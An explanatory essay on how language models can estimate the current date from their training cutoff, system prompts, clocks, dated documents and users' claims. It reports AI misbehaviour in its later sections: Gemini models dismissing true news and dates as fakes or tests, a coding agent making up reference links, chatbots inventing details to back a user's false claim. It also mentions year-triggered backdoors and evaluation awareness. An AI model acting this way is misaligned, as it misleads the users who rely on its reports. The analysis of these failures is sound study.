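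Judging the cutoff from remembered events still gives a date that is somewhat early, because coverage of the final months is thin. The gap between Anthropic's published reliable cutoff and the later end of the training data gives a rough idea of how early. It is one month for Claude Sonnet 3.7, two for Claude Sonnet 4, and six for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It therefore seems reasonable for a model to add a few months to its estimate if it has checked its memory of events, and closer to nine if it has only a remembered date to go on.

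A model can make this correction twice by mistake. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a lag of six months, counted from August 2025. Anthropic's help page gives that month as the end of the model's training data, but Anthropic's technical documentation lists it as the reliable cutoff and gives January 2026 as the end of the data. The lag from January is less than a month. A lag counted from the reliable cutoff already includes the final months, which the training data covers thinly, so a model that uses one should not also correct for them.

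The correction also makes the estimate less certain. If the correction has a standard deviation of six months and is independent of the rest of the estimate, the estimate's standard deviation rises from 7.3 to 9.4 months.

### Which year to name

Users often want only the year, and the year of the cutoff is usually a poor guess. With a six-month lag and the two service periods weighted by runs, the example gives these credences:

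| Cutoff at the end of | Cutoff year | One year later | Two years later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 28% | 53% | 19% | 0% |
| April | 11% | 61% | 28% | 0% |
| June | 0% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| September | 0% | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| December | 0% | 33% | 50% | 17% |

For most cutoffs, the most likely year is the one after the cutoff year, and for a cutoff at the end of November or December it is the year after that. The training data of the OLMo2 models ended in December 2023, so the last row applies to them. In that row, 2025 has a credence of one half and 2023 has none, whereas the fine-tuned models gave 2023 more than half of their probability.

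The zeros depend on the fixed six-month lag, and a model with a cutoff early in the year and a short lag is an exception to the pattern. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, came out two and a half months after its January 2026 cutoff. With that lag, the same calculation gives 2026 a credence of 47 percent and 2027 a credence of 43 percent. But the model could not have learned its own lag from pre-training, so it should have assumed the more typical six months and favored 2027.

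A model can't be certain of the date, but answering only "I cannot know" discards useful information. If an agent using the model with a June 2026 cutoff has to put a year in a search query, 2027 will be correct in two thirds of its runs. If the agent instead treated the ten years from 2026 to 2035 as equally likely, any year it chose would have a credence of only 10 percent.

The estimate is also useful when the agent does not need to name a date. In the same example, a security certificate that expires at the end of March 2027 has already expired in 83 percent of runs, because only the first three months of service fall before then. The agent has a strong reason to look for a clock before reporting that the certificate is valid.

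### How far past models are a guide

This estimate may be wrong if developers change how long they wait between cutoff and release, and a model's pre-training data cannot show how long its own release took. Past lags have changed, though not all in one direction. Anthropic's fell from six months for two Claude 3 models to between two and four months for the models it released in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 ten months after its cutoff, but GPT-6 Astra only four months after its own, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives as April 30, 2026. Google's lags grew over the same period.

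Service periods may be getting shorter. The Claude models released in 2025 and since withdrawn lasted 12 to 14 months, compared with about two years for Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Opus 3. This is partly because no model released in 2025 could have served two years by now. But Google replaced Gemini 3.5 Flash on October 8, 2026, less than five months after its release, redirecting its requests to a newer model. Notice periods limit how quickly some other models can be withdrawn. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and OpenAI normally gives at least six months for its generally available ones.

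A model can allow for such changes by widening its estimate. If the lag and the service period were both half as long as in the example, the expected date would be 8 months after the cutoff instead of 16. If both were twice as long, it would be 32 months after. A model that assigns a probability of one quarter to each of these possibilities and one half to the original figures should expect a date 18 months after its cutoff. Doubt about the past pattern therefore makes the estimate later, because doubling adds 16 months while halving removes only 8, and is no reason to assume that no time has passed.

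The model may also not know which model it is, since input sent through an API may not name it, but it can still estimate the date if it knows its cutoff. If it treats itself as equally likely to be any of the ten models in the table with a known service period, and use is spread evenly over each model's service period, it should expect a date about 14 months after its cutoff. If it instead weights the ten by their number of runs, assuming each is used equally every month, it should expect a date about 15.5 months after its cutoff.

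Knowing the developer helps more than choosing between those rules. For the seven Claude models among the ten, the expected date is 12 or 13 months after the cutoff. For the two OpenAI models it is 21 or 22 months, although two models are little evidence. A model that is wrong about its identity can make a worse estimate than one that doesn't know its identity. For example, gpt-oss adopted GPT-3.5's cutoff of September 2021. A model that did this and added 16 months would arrive at January 2023, two and a half years before gpt-oss came out.

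## Dates from system prompts, tools, documents and users

A model that has started from the wrong cutoff can still get the date right if its input contains a good source. Even with the right cutoff, the estimate covers more than a year, so almost any statement of the date is useful. How useful depends on how often the source would give the same date if that date were false, and each kind of source has its own typical errors:

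| Source | Typical errors | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Somebody typed in a date and never updated it, or the conversation resumed weeks later | Too early |
| Clock tool | The clock uses another time zone | Off by up to a day |
| Clock tool | Somebody set the clock for a test | Off by any amount |
| Web page or file | The text is old | Earlier than today by any amount |
| User | A slip, an invented scenario or a false claim with a motive | Off by any amount |

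### System prompts

A date that software inserts at the start of a conversation becomes wrong if the user returns a month later or a long task runs past midnight. A date the operator typed by hand falls further behind every day. Both errors make the date too early, so today is no earlier than the date in the prompt unless the operator is simulating a later date.

A date's format is a clue to its origin. "2026-08-10 14:32" probably came from software, whereas "It is 2026" looks like something a person wrote once.

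An agent also needs to know whether the operator supplied the text. Anthropic warns Claude in its prompts that users can put tagged text in their own messages and claim it comes from Anthropic. A date in such a tag is only as reliable as the user. Models can sometimes identify where a date came from. In *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling*, tanaikech (2025) put the date in a request to Gemini's API and asked the model for its source. The model correctly pointed to the "Current information" in the request.

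### Clock tools

Most computers correct their clocks over the internet, so a reading is usually right to within a second. Large errors have specific causes. Developers sometimes freeze the clock on a test machine to make results repeatable. A virtual machine restored from a saved copy may resume with its clock at the time of the save. A device that has lost its settings may restart at January 1, 1970, the date from which many systems count time, so an agent should recognize that date as a fault.

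Time zones cause smaller errors. Many servers use Coordinated Universal Time, so when it is 8 p.m. on December 5 in New York, they already show December 6. If a clock and a system prompt differ by one day, time zones are therefore the likely cause, whereas a difference of three months probably means that somebody changed the clock or forgot to update the prompt.

### Sources that share a clock

Suppose an operator's software reads the server's clock and puts the date in the system prompt. The agent then runs the `date` command on the same server and gets the same date. The agent should expect this match whether the clock is right or wrong, so the second reading has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that the date is right. Agreement between two independent clocks would be stronger evidence. If one clock in 100 is wrong, both will be wrong in only 1 of 10,000 runs, and even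 then they will rarely show the same wrong date. With a shared clock, the prompt and the tool will show the same wrong date in 1 of 100 runs. The `date` command can still show how much time has passed since the conversation began.

Many of the dates an agent finds in its workspace, including those in log entries and on files it has just created, come from the same machine's clock, so they don't independently confirm each other. A reading from another machine is better evidence. Web servers normally include their current time in a header of each response. Similarly, five news sites that reprint one agency's report with its date count as one source.

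### Dated documents

If a file contains an entry written on November 3, 2026, today is November 3, 2026 or later. The entry doesn't show how much later, so an agent should never take the date in a file as today's date. When the agent has read many files, the newest gives the closest lower bound on today's date.

How tight the bound is depends on the number of pages. If a page's age is equally likely to be anything from zero to 24 months, the expected age of the newest of n pages is

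24 ÷ (n + 1) months

If the pages an agent finds are spread evenly over the past two years, a single page is 12 months old on average, the newest of five is 4 months old, and the newest of 23 is one month old. On a news site that publishes every day, the newest page can be just a day old. This doesn't work if the search or source excludes recent pages. An agent that adds "2024" to its searches, or reads a folder copied a year ago, can go through hundreds of documents without finding a recent one.

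Many dates in a document do not show when it was written. A conference page may give a date next March, and magazines often carry a cover date some weeks after publication. Only the date of writing, or the date of an event that the text reports as past, is a lower bound on the current date.

A backdated document still gives a valid lower bound on the current date. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) had an agent build a version history of Anthropic's prompts to compare them, with fake dates that matched each prompt's publication. An agent that found those files and trusted the dates would set this bound earlier than necessary.

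Dates that are too late cause trouble because the page with the newest date is the most likely to have this error. If one page in 100 has a date in the future, an agent that reads 50 pages has a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one such page and about a 9 percent chance of seeing at least two. It is safer to use the newest date that a second, unrelated page supports.

### A user's word

For the model with a cutoff at the end of June 2026, the estimate from the cutoff gives any particular month of 2028 a prior of about 3 percent. Suppose a user mentions that it is March 2028. Suppose also that an honest speaker gets the month right 98 percent of the time and spreads the errors evenly over 59 other months. If it is some other month, the chance that an honest speaker names March 2028 is 0.02 ÷ 59, or about 0.00034. The credence that it is March 2028 becomes

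(0.03 × 0.98) ÷ (0.03 × 0.98 + 0.97 × 0.00034) ≈ 0.99

The claim was improbable beforehand, but a false claim would have been far less likely to name this very month.

Now suppose that the agent is holding a report under embargo until March 2028, and the user wants it released. Some people in this position will claim that it is March 2028 whatever the date. If 5 percent of speakers would assert that month when it is false, and 95 percent when it is true, the credence becomes

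(0.03 × 0.95) ÷ (0.03 × 0.95 + 0.97 × 0.05) ≈ 0.37

These speakers are nearly as reliable as the honest ones when it really is March. The credence falls because their false claims are all for the same month, which makes a false claim of March 2028 about 150 times more likely than before.

The next table repeats the calculation for a month with one tenth the prior probability. The first row uses the honest speaker, and the other rows assume that 95 percent of speakers state the month when it is correct.

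| Chance that a speaker names the month when it is false | Credence if the prior is 3% | Credence if the prior is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.034% (honest slips) | 99% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 74% |
| 1% | 75% | 22% |
| 5% | 37% | 5% |

The much odder date has a credence of 90 percent when the speaker is honest, while the more ordinary date has a credence of only 37 percent when the speaker has a motive to lie. An agent deciding whether to believe a user should therefore pay more attention to what the user would gain from the date than to how surprising it is.

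Pierre-Simon Laplace made a similar comparison in 1814. A witness reports that somebody drew number 79 from an urn of a thousand numbers. A witness with no reason to prefer any number would name 79 in only one of 999 false reports, but a witness who has staked money on 79 might name it in one of every two or three.

A person's motive to lie is a reason to doubt the date they give only if that date would help them. A customer who wants to return a coat after the deadline might pretend that it is still November, but has no reason to pretend that it is January. Dates that users mention in passing, as in "my flight is tomorrow, March 3", are usually good evidence, because the user has no reason to lie about them.

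Real slips follow patterns, such as writing last year's date in early January or being a month off around the turn of the month. If every slip named a neighboring month, and nearby months were equally likely beforehand, the agent should be 98 percent confident of March and split the other 2 percent between February and April. Being a month off matters only close to a deadline.

A user who writes "Imagine it is 2031" is setting up a fiction and could do so in any year, so the request is hardly evidence of the date. The agent should use 2031 inside the fiction and its own estimate of the date for anything outside it, such as a web search.

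### Dates before the training cutoff

March 2028 was unlikely but quite possible. If the user says it is March 2025, the claim conflicts with the model's training data, which includes later text. The prior is then close to zero, say one in a million to allow for the model being mistaken about its data. The honest speaker's statement has a likelihood ratio of about 2,900, which raises the credence to only 0.3 percent. An honest user has probably made a slip, or someone has resent an old message.

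This treatment is right only for dates before the cutoff. The assistant in the Cursor thread that claimed a correct date was in the future wrongly treated a date after the cutoff as equally impossible. A date one to three years after the cutoff falls within or close to a model's normal period of use.

The argument depends on the model being right about its cutoff, but the usual error does not weaken it. Most models place their cutoff too early, so a date before the apparent cutoff is even further before the real one. The argument can fail if a model places its cutoff too late, perhaps because it mistook a forecast or a novel for a report, or because the system prompt contains the wrong date. The model can check for this, as it would for a cutoff that seems too early, by trying to recall ordinary events from after the user's date.

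An operator may also set a past date on purpose, like the developer who needed tests frozen on an earlier day. The agent can then do the task as if it were that date without believing that it is.

### Whether trust needs a reason

Both calculations about March 2028 needed a figure for how often speakers give the wrong month. At the start of a run, an agent may know nothing about the speaker. Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer in that position may simply believe what people say.

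David Hume argued in 1748 that we trust testimony because experience has shown us that reports usually match the facts. Philosophers call this view reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to other kinds of evidence. Hume added that we should believe a report of a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. Richard Price objected in 1767 that we rightly believe newspaper reports of lottery results, although any particular result is far less likely than a misprint. The 99 percent calculation shows that Price was right about lotteries, because a misprint would also have to produce that particular result.

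Elizabeth Fricker's version of reductionism requires less. Hearers must judge whether this particular speaker is sincere and competent on the subject and stay alert for signs of trouble, but they do not have to show that people in general are reliable.

Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that people naturally tend to speak the truth and to believe each other, and that children could not learn anything otherwise. Tyler Burge similarly argued in 1993 that a person may accept what others present as true, if it is intelligible, unless there are stronger reasons against it. C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992) argues against Hume that nobody has personally checked more than a tiny share of the reports they believe, and that much of what we call experience comes from other people.

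Coady's objection applies even more strongly to a language model, which learned nearly everything it knows from text and has never compared anybody's statement with a calendar. But that text includes a huge number of statements about dates, and other text confirms or corrects many of them. A model can learn from this that people rarely get the month wrong. This evidence is also testimony, so a strict follower of Hume would not accept it.

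The two sides give much the same advice about everyday dates. Reid and Burge would have the agent believe the user who mentions March 2028, and Fricker would find nothing suspicious about that user. Burge's exception for stronger reasons and Fricker's demand for vigilance both apply when the user wants the embargoed report. The two sides differ over someone the agent knows nothing about. Reid's default of trust seems better there, and the reason is of the kind Hume asked for. The date is easy to find out, and few people gain anything by lying about it.

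The default applies to people, not to clocks. We trust instruments because of their track record, and a date that software has inserted in a system prompt is more like an instrument reading than a person's word.

### When the prompt and a newer document disagree

Suppose the system prompt gives the date as August 10, 2026, but the agent finds a release announcement dated November 20, 2026 on a software project's website. Either the prompt is out of date or the announcement has the wrong date. An announcement from July would be consistent with the prompt, because websites often keep old pages.

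Some assumed figures show how to weigh the two. Before it opens the page, the agent gives a credence of 5 percent to the prompt being more than three months out of date, which is odds of 1 to 19. If the prompt is that old, the chance of finding an announcement like this is 60 percent. If the prompt is right, the chance is 1 percent, because projects rarely put a date months ahead on a finished release. The likelihood ratio is 60, so

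1/19 × 60 ≈ 3.2

which is a credence of about 76 percent that the prompt is out of date. If the agent then finds an unrelated news report dated November 28, with the same likelihood ratio, the odds rise to about 190 to 1, or 99.5 percent. Another page on the project's own site that repeats the release date would add almost nothing.

The format of the date in the prompt can change the result. If it includes the hour and minute, software probably inserted it, and the agent might start with a credence of only 0.5 percent that the date is that old. The announcement raises that to 23 percent, and the news report raises it to 95 percent. One surprising page is therefore not enough reason to abandon a date that probably came from a working clock, though two independent pages nearly are.

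After rejecting August 10, the agent should treat November 28 as the earliest possible date, not as today's date. It should remove earlier dates from the estimate based on its cutoff and rescale the probabilities of the remaining dates. Today is probably very close to November 28 if the news site publishes daily and this is its latest report, but it could be months later if the agent found the report through a search that returned pages of all ages.

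### Learned knowledge against supplied text

These calculations help only if models take notice of the text they receive. Researchers usually test this by giving a model a sentence that contradicts something it learned in training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, used 450 questions, mostly about the makers of films and books, and divided them by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Each model received a false statement, such as the wrong director of a film, followed by the question. In another version, the model answered the question first and saw the false statement afterwards. A smaller test with 100 of these questions told the model to use its own knowledge instead of the document. These are the shares of answers that followed the false statement:

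| Model | Statement alone, well-known subjects | After answering, little-known subjects | After answering, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false statement every time. The instruction made more difference than anything else in the study.

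If dates work in the same way, a model will accept a date most readily before it has stated a year. An agent that has already written "2024" in the conversation may resist a later correction. The act of answering seems to matter, because GPT-5.5 followed the false statement 84 percent of the time when its own answer appeared earlier in the conversation, and 98 percent of the time when a single message only told it what it had said before.

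Jeripity Venkata suggests protecting models from false documents by telling them to check unverified claims against their own knowledge. This could work for claims about who directed a film, but it is bad advice for the current date, because the model's knowledge is usually out of date.

Small changes in wording also matter. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models of up to 32 billion weights statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Changing only the form of the question shifted the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points. A fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the false capital made every model more likely to accept it. Larger models tended to rely more on memory. The best way to supply a date may therefore differ between models, and one successful test with one prompt is weak evidence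 that a method works.

Most of these experiments use facts that never change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which supplied text persuaded models least about facts that change over time or that people dispute. This is worrying because the date changes every day. But that earlier work did not test the date itself, and several of the Qwen models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested always answered with the year given in the prompt.

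A passage can also be true but belong to another time. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked models who held a post on some past date and gave them a passage about the present holder. This lowered the scores of five models by 48 percent on average. When they asked about the present and supplied a passage about a former holder, the scores fell by only 18 percent. GPT-4o took its answer from the misleading newer passage 40 percent of the time when the passages had no dates, and 15 percent of the time when they did. The models are now old, but a tool that returns web pages to an agent should return their dates too, since this takes little effort.

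### Yielding to users

Models often give up a correct answer when a user disagrees, which researchers call sycophancy. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the question "Are you sure?", which contains no information, changed 4 to 11 percent of answers, and that an explicit false claim changed 15 to 34 percent. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which chat models gave up 10 to 80 percent of their correct answers after this kind of challenge, depending on the model and the wording.

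Some models also make up details to support a user's false claim. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes chatbots that can correctly state that the film *Good Will Hunting* has no scene referring to Hitler. After some pressure from the user, many agree that it does and describe the scene. An agent that accepts a false date might similarly invent news from that date.

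These studies count yielding as a failure because the model's original answer was right. With dates, the user is often right and the model wrong, so an agent that never yields would be worse than one that always does. An agent should yield more often to true claims than to false ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) suggests that vague challenges do not help with this, because they made models abandon correct answers without leading them to correct wrong ones. Somebody who sees an agent using the wrong year should therefore tell it the date, so that it has a specific claim to evaluate.

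*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of 103,939 replies, found that whether a model yielded to the user depended mainly on how hard the user's claim was to verify and whether the model's safety training covered it. Removing this factor from the statistical analysis reduced the analysis's explanatory power by 0.485, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect account of the replies. Removing the model family reduced it by 0.139, and removing the user's tactic by only 0.009. On difficult puzzles, two models that had yielded 19.2 and 12.5 percent of the time did not yield at all when they reasoned at length.

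That improvement may not carry over to dates, because a model can solve a puzzle by reasoning alone but can't establish the current date that way. If the agent has a clock, though, a claim about the date is one of the easiest to verify.

A model may also give up a correct date when a user keeps insisting on a different one. *SPINE* (2026) tested models over many turns of pressure and points out that safety training teaches them to refuse when a user presses them to endorse a stereotype, but that no comparable training teaches them to hold on to a correct fact. A user who repeats a date ten times has still supplied only one piece of evidence, and the repetition may even suggest that the user has a motive for wanting the model to accept the date.

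### Instructions from Google and Anthropic

Some developers add instructions to make models use the date they receive. For questions that need recent information, Google's *Prompting strategies* recommends a system prompt line telling Gemini 3 Flash that it "MUST follow the provided current time (date and year) when formulating search queries". The line ends with "Remember it is 2026 this year." Another line gives the model's cutoff as January 2025. That cutoff is 11 months old at the start of 2026 and 23 months old at the end, so a model that searched for news from its cutoff year would be searching the wrong year throughout 2026.

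If a developer forgets to update the reminder, it will be wrong from January 1, 2027. The prompt will then contain a supplied date in 2027 and a reminder that the year is 2026. The model should follow the supplied date, since software probably updates it. Developers could avoid the problem by having software fill in the year in both places.

Google also warns users of its cloud platform that Gemini 3 may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts. It suggests telling the model to treat the supplied context as "the absolute limit of truth". This instruction suits a fictional setting, but it is too strong for dates, because a model that obeyed it completely would have to accept a date from before its own training cutoff.

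Anthropic used to state in Claude's system prompt who the US president was. The February 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 included the statement that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on January 20, 2025. A much earlier Claude prompt included it too, and gave a cutoff of October 2024. The AI Download's *Claude's System Prompt* notes that the model therefore could not have known about the inauguration.

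Opus 4.6 needed the line for a different reason, because its reliable cutoff was the end of May 2025, four months after the inauguration. Willison explains that the model would otherwise deny that Trump was president. It had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election, and coverage of the new presidency was still thin, so true reports that he had won resembled the earlier false claim. The line disappeared with Opus 4.7, which Willison attributes to its later cutoff of January 2026. That may be only part of the explanation, since Anthropic's January 2026 prompt for Opus 4.5 listed the same cutoff as Opus 4.6 but did not include the line.

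A statement that names the current president goes out of date just as a typed year does, but more slowly. It stays true for about a term of office, unless the president dies or resigns, whereas "Remember it is 2026" lasts a year at most. Adding the inauguration date makes the statement safer, because that date will still be correct after the president leaves office.

More recent prompts distinguish between the operator's reports and users' reports. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) instructs Claude to confirm the events in its notice about the two suspended models. When a user reports some other event from after the cutoff, Claude should neither confirm nor deny it unless it can search. This rule covers what Claude says, and Claude can still consider some reports more likely than others. If a user with nothing to gain mentions that a prime minister resigned last week,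 the report is probably true, and an agent drafting a letter to that prime minister has good reason to look it up first.

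## When a surprising date is taken for a test or a fiction

Some models conclude that events after their cutoff are made up. The best-known examples come from Google's Gemini models, which have treated correct dates and true news as a trick, satire or a test.

### Gemini 3 in November 2025

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder, got access to Gemini 3 a day before Google released it on November 18, 2025. When he told the model the date, it replied that he was trying to trick it. BusinessGhana reports that he then showed it news articles, images and Google search results, which the model called AI-generated fakes. In Karpathy's account, quoted in *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, the model listed "dead giveaways" that real Wikipedia entries were fabricated and cited tiny details in image thumbnails as evidence that they were fake too.

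Karpathy later realized he had left the model's search tool off. With the tool on, the model searched and confirmed the date and some of the headlines he had shown it, such as a delay to the video game Grand Theft Auto VI. It wrote, "My internal clock was wrong," although it has no internal clock, and apologized for "gaslighting" him.

The search reasonably counted for more than the articles. Everything the model had seen until then came through Karpathy. Someone trying to deceive it could have faked ten articles almost as easily as one, but faking the results of a search the model ran itself would have been much harder.

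The model's real mistake was to start from the assumption, reported by BusinessGhana, that the year was 2024. Google gives the model's training cutoff as January 2025, so its training data ruled out 2024. November 2025 was less than ten months after the cutoff, an ordinary time for the model to be running.

This was a single conversation, and Karpathy suspected he had an early version with an outdated system prompt. It can't show how common the problem was, but users reported similar exchanges before and after it.

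### Reasoning traces from other conversations

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and some products show users this text, or a summary of it, as a reasoning trace. The forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* includes a trace from April 3, 2025, in which the model listed four possible explanations for the date the user had given it: a typo, which it ranked as most likely, a sincere mistake, a test of the model, and a wrong clock on the user's computer. The list leaves out the correct explanation, that the model's own date was a year behind. In *Time craziness from the past*, another user sent Gemini 2.5 a screenshot of a phone showing the date, and the model called it "hypothetical".

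A participant in the first thread shared a picture from a security camera, and Gemini objected to the year. The participant played along and eventually convinced the model that it was in April 2024 and was receiving information from someone in 2025. The model accepted time travel instead of the ordinary explanation that its training had ended some time earlier.

By February 2026, even search results did not always convince a model of the current date. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) gives excerpts from traces by Gemini 3.0 Pro. Asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth. But in its trace, it noted that the news reports it had found were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, and wrote, "That screams alternate reality or satire to me." Asked about the leading language models, it described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as fictional projections. Asked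 about the vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show*, it called the search results "almost certainly simulated" in its trace and counted the date in the prompt, February 12, 2026, as further evidence.

The post's author found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer after spending a lot of time and tokens on its hypothetical scenarios. The author chose the examples, so they do not show how often this happens. *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* cites another user, who said that Gemini doubted the date in a substantial fraction of their Cursor sessions and sometimes doubted web searches too.

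This reasoning can do harm even when most of the answers are correct. When the user asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the model assumed in one of the traces that the user wanted a "future forecast" framed as "current news". A model that acted on this assumption would present its guesses as things that had happened. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes a coding agent that offered to add references about a war to a website. The agent had made up the links, which led nowhere, and it then explained why it thought 2026 was in the future. A participant in the Gemini 2.5 thread also warned that the model may keep blaming a fault in a company's network on the date set on its computers, so that the user looks for a clock error that does not exist.

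It is unclear whether the newest Gemini models still reason this way. The post about the coding agent is undated and does not name the version. Google released its Gemini 4 models in the autumn of 2026. 凤凰网's *给Gemini道歉，请自觉排队* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives November 18 as the release date of one of them, Neon, and quotes a popular comment that Neon had fixed everything people disliked about earlier Gemini models. The comment is too general to show anything about how Neon handles dates, and nobody seems to have published comparable traces from Gemini 4.

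### The argument from improbability

The traces never set out their argument in full, but it seems to go like this:

1. The events in these reports are very improbable.
2. Staged evidence is common in my situation.
3. So these reports are probably staged.

The first premise is partly wrong. In one trace, the model treated Donald Trump's election victory as part of a "counterfactual scenario", although the election took place in November 2024, before the model's cutoff. Once a model accepts that result, a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president is no longer surprising. A model that counts the victory, the second term and Vance's vice presidency as separate improbable events will judge the reports to be far stranger than they are.

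Many events after a model's cutoff really are improbable, but it is still a mistake to conclude from this that reports of them are part of a test or a fiction. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 surprising things could happen in a given year, each independently with a 1 percent chance. On average ten of them will happen, and the chance that none does is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Real events are not independent, which makes a quiet year more likely, but a year without any surprises would still be very unusual. A model that runs a year after its cutoff should therefore expect to read some news it would have thought unlikely, though it can't know which.

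This still leaves the particular event. If the model gave it a chance of 1 in 1,000, the report looks like strong evidence of staging. But Bayes' rule compares two probabilities, and the argument uses only one of them. The other is the chance that someone staging the evidence would have chosen this event out of all the things they could have made up:

likelihood ratio for staging = chance that a fabricator picks this story ÷ chance that real news contains it

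Take the renamed Department of War. Suppose that before searching, the model gives a credence of 10 percent to its search results being staged, and a chance of 1 in 1,000 to the US government renaming its defense department in the year after the cutoff. If the government did so, real search results about the department would almost certainly mention it. The outcome then depends on the fabricator:

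| Chance that a fabricator picks this story | Likelihood ratio for staging | Credence that the results are staged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (certain) | 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 200 | 5 | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 | 5% |

The argument in the traces works only under an assumption like the one in the first row, that anyone who staged the results would certainly have written about this renaming. But a fabricator could instead have written that the department was abolished, merged with another or put under a film star, or could have left it alone. If a fabricator was as unlikely to choose the renaming as it was to happen in reality, its oddity doesn't favor either explanation, and the credence stays at 10 percent. Price's defense of lottery reports depends on the same point.

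The cancellation is not always complete. In the second row, the fabricator likes dramatic stories and is five times as likely to invent this one as it is to happen, so the report is some evidence of staging. Satirists also prefer such stories, and an absurd report about a senator is probably satire. Most of the news doubted in the traces was less dramatic, such as the version numbers of language models.

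The same comparison applies to the date. The trace that treated February 12, 2026 as a sign of a simulation did not ask how often real runs have such a date. With the lag and service periods used earlier to estimate the date from the cutoff, a model with a January 2025 cutoff should give 2026 a credence of 53 percent. Suppose people who invent a date choose evenly among the ten years from 2020 to 2029, so that 10 percent of them pick 2026. A model that was 10 percent confident that its prompt would contain an invented date should then become less suspicious on reading "2026":

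1/9 × 0.10/0.53 ≈ 0.02

which is a credence of about 2 percent. The date seems odd only to a model that assumes, as Rip Van Winkle did, that no time has passed.

Gemini's "dead giveaways" are weak evidence for a related reason. Anyone who looks for flaws in a small, compressed picture will usually find some. If a search for suspicious details finds some in 90 percent of fake thumbnails and 80 percent of real ones, finding such details has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. A model that has decided a picture is fake may not consider how often it would have found the same flaws in a real one.

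If a model suspects that a user is lying about the date, a search can show that the user was right. But a model that suspects its whole environment is simulated can dismiss the search results as part of the simulation. A hypothesis that fits every possible search result equally well gains no support from any of them, so the model would have to justify its suspicion entirely by how common such simulations are.

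### What is right about the suspicion

Language models often encounter staged situations. Developers test models extensively before releasing them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers assessments of weapons risks, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, as well as testing by outside organizations. It also has a section on evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Post-training may add a far larger number of artificial tasks.

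The share of staged runs falls sharply after release, when ordinary users send most of the input. A model that learned during training to expect staged tasks would then be using an outdated estimate of how common they are, much as it relies on an outdated year. The second premise may therefore be true of the model's training but a poor guide to the present run.

Some tests and training methods do use invented dates. Van Adrichem and colleagues told models that the current year was anything from 1900 to 2250. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) describes training in which a model must answer as of a given cutoff date. A second model critiques the answer. It may accept a statement that an event was scheduled, if people knew of the plan by the cutoff, but must reject one that treats an event after the cutoff as having happened. A model trained on many such examples could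 learn that a date in its input is often part of an exercise.

This is a weaker reason to doubt a date such as February 2026 than it may seem. That exercise is meant to stop a model from using what it knows about later events, so the assigned date has to be earlier than some of the model's knowledge. If the date is a year after the training cutoff, the model has no later knowledge to hold back.

Believing every supplied date also has risks. Van Adrichem and colleagues point to research in which an attacker changes the current year to set off a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger. The time traveler in the Gemini thread shows how far a persistent user can lead a model with a false story. Some doubt about dates is therefore useful, as long as it is based on how reliable the source is rather than how strange the present looks.

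### A test can have the true date

In the traces, the model switches between claiming that it is in a test and claiming that the date is false, but neither claim implies the other. Karpathy was testing an unreleased model, in the everyday sense of the word, and the date he gave was correct. A developer may write a test about an imaginary company and still let software insert the real date. Conversely, a model in ordinary use gets a false date if the operator has forgotten to update the prompt.

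Keeping the two questions apart makes a large difference to the numbers. Suppose a model gives a credence of 30 percent to being in a test, which is probably much too high for a model in service. Suppose also that nine tests in ten have the true date, as do about 99 percent of ordinary runs. These figures are again only illustrative:

| | Date is true | Date is false |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 0.27 | 0.03 |
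| Ordinary use | 0.69 | 0.01 |

The model should be 96 percent confident in the date. If it became certain it was in a test, its confidence would fall only to 90 percent (0.27 / 0.30). To reject the date, it would need a reason to think that this test had changed the date, and a general feeling that the situation is artificial is not enough.

Even if someone invented one document in the input, the news in the search results may be real, so a model that finds a made-up company in its task has no reason to conclude that the vice president named in the news is made up too.

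### Possible causes

Nobody outside Google can say with confidence why Gemini reasoned this way. One hypothesis is that its training included so many staged scenarios that it came to expect them everywhere. If so, the doubts should become more frequent as that training goes on. A developer could check this by asking the same questions of versions of the model saved at different stages.

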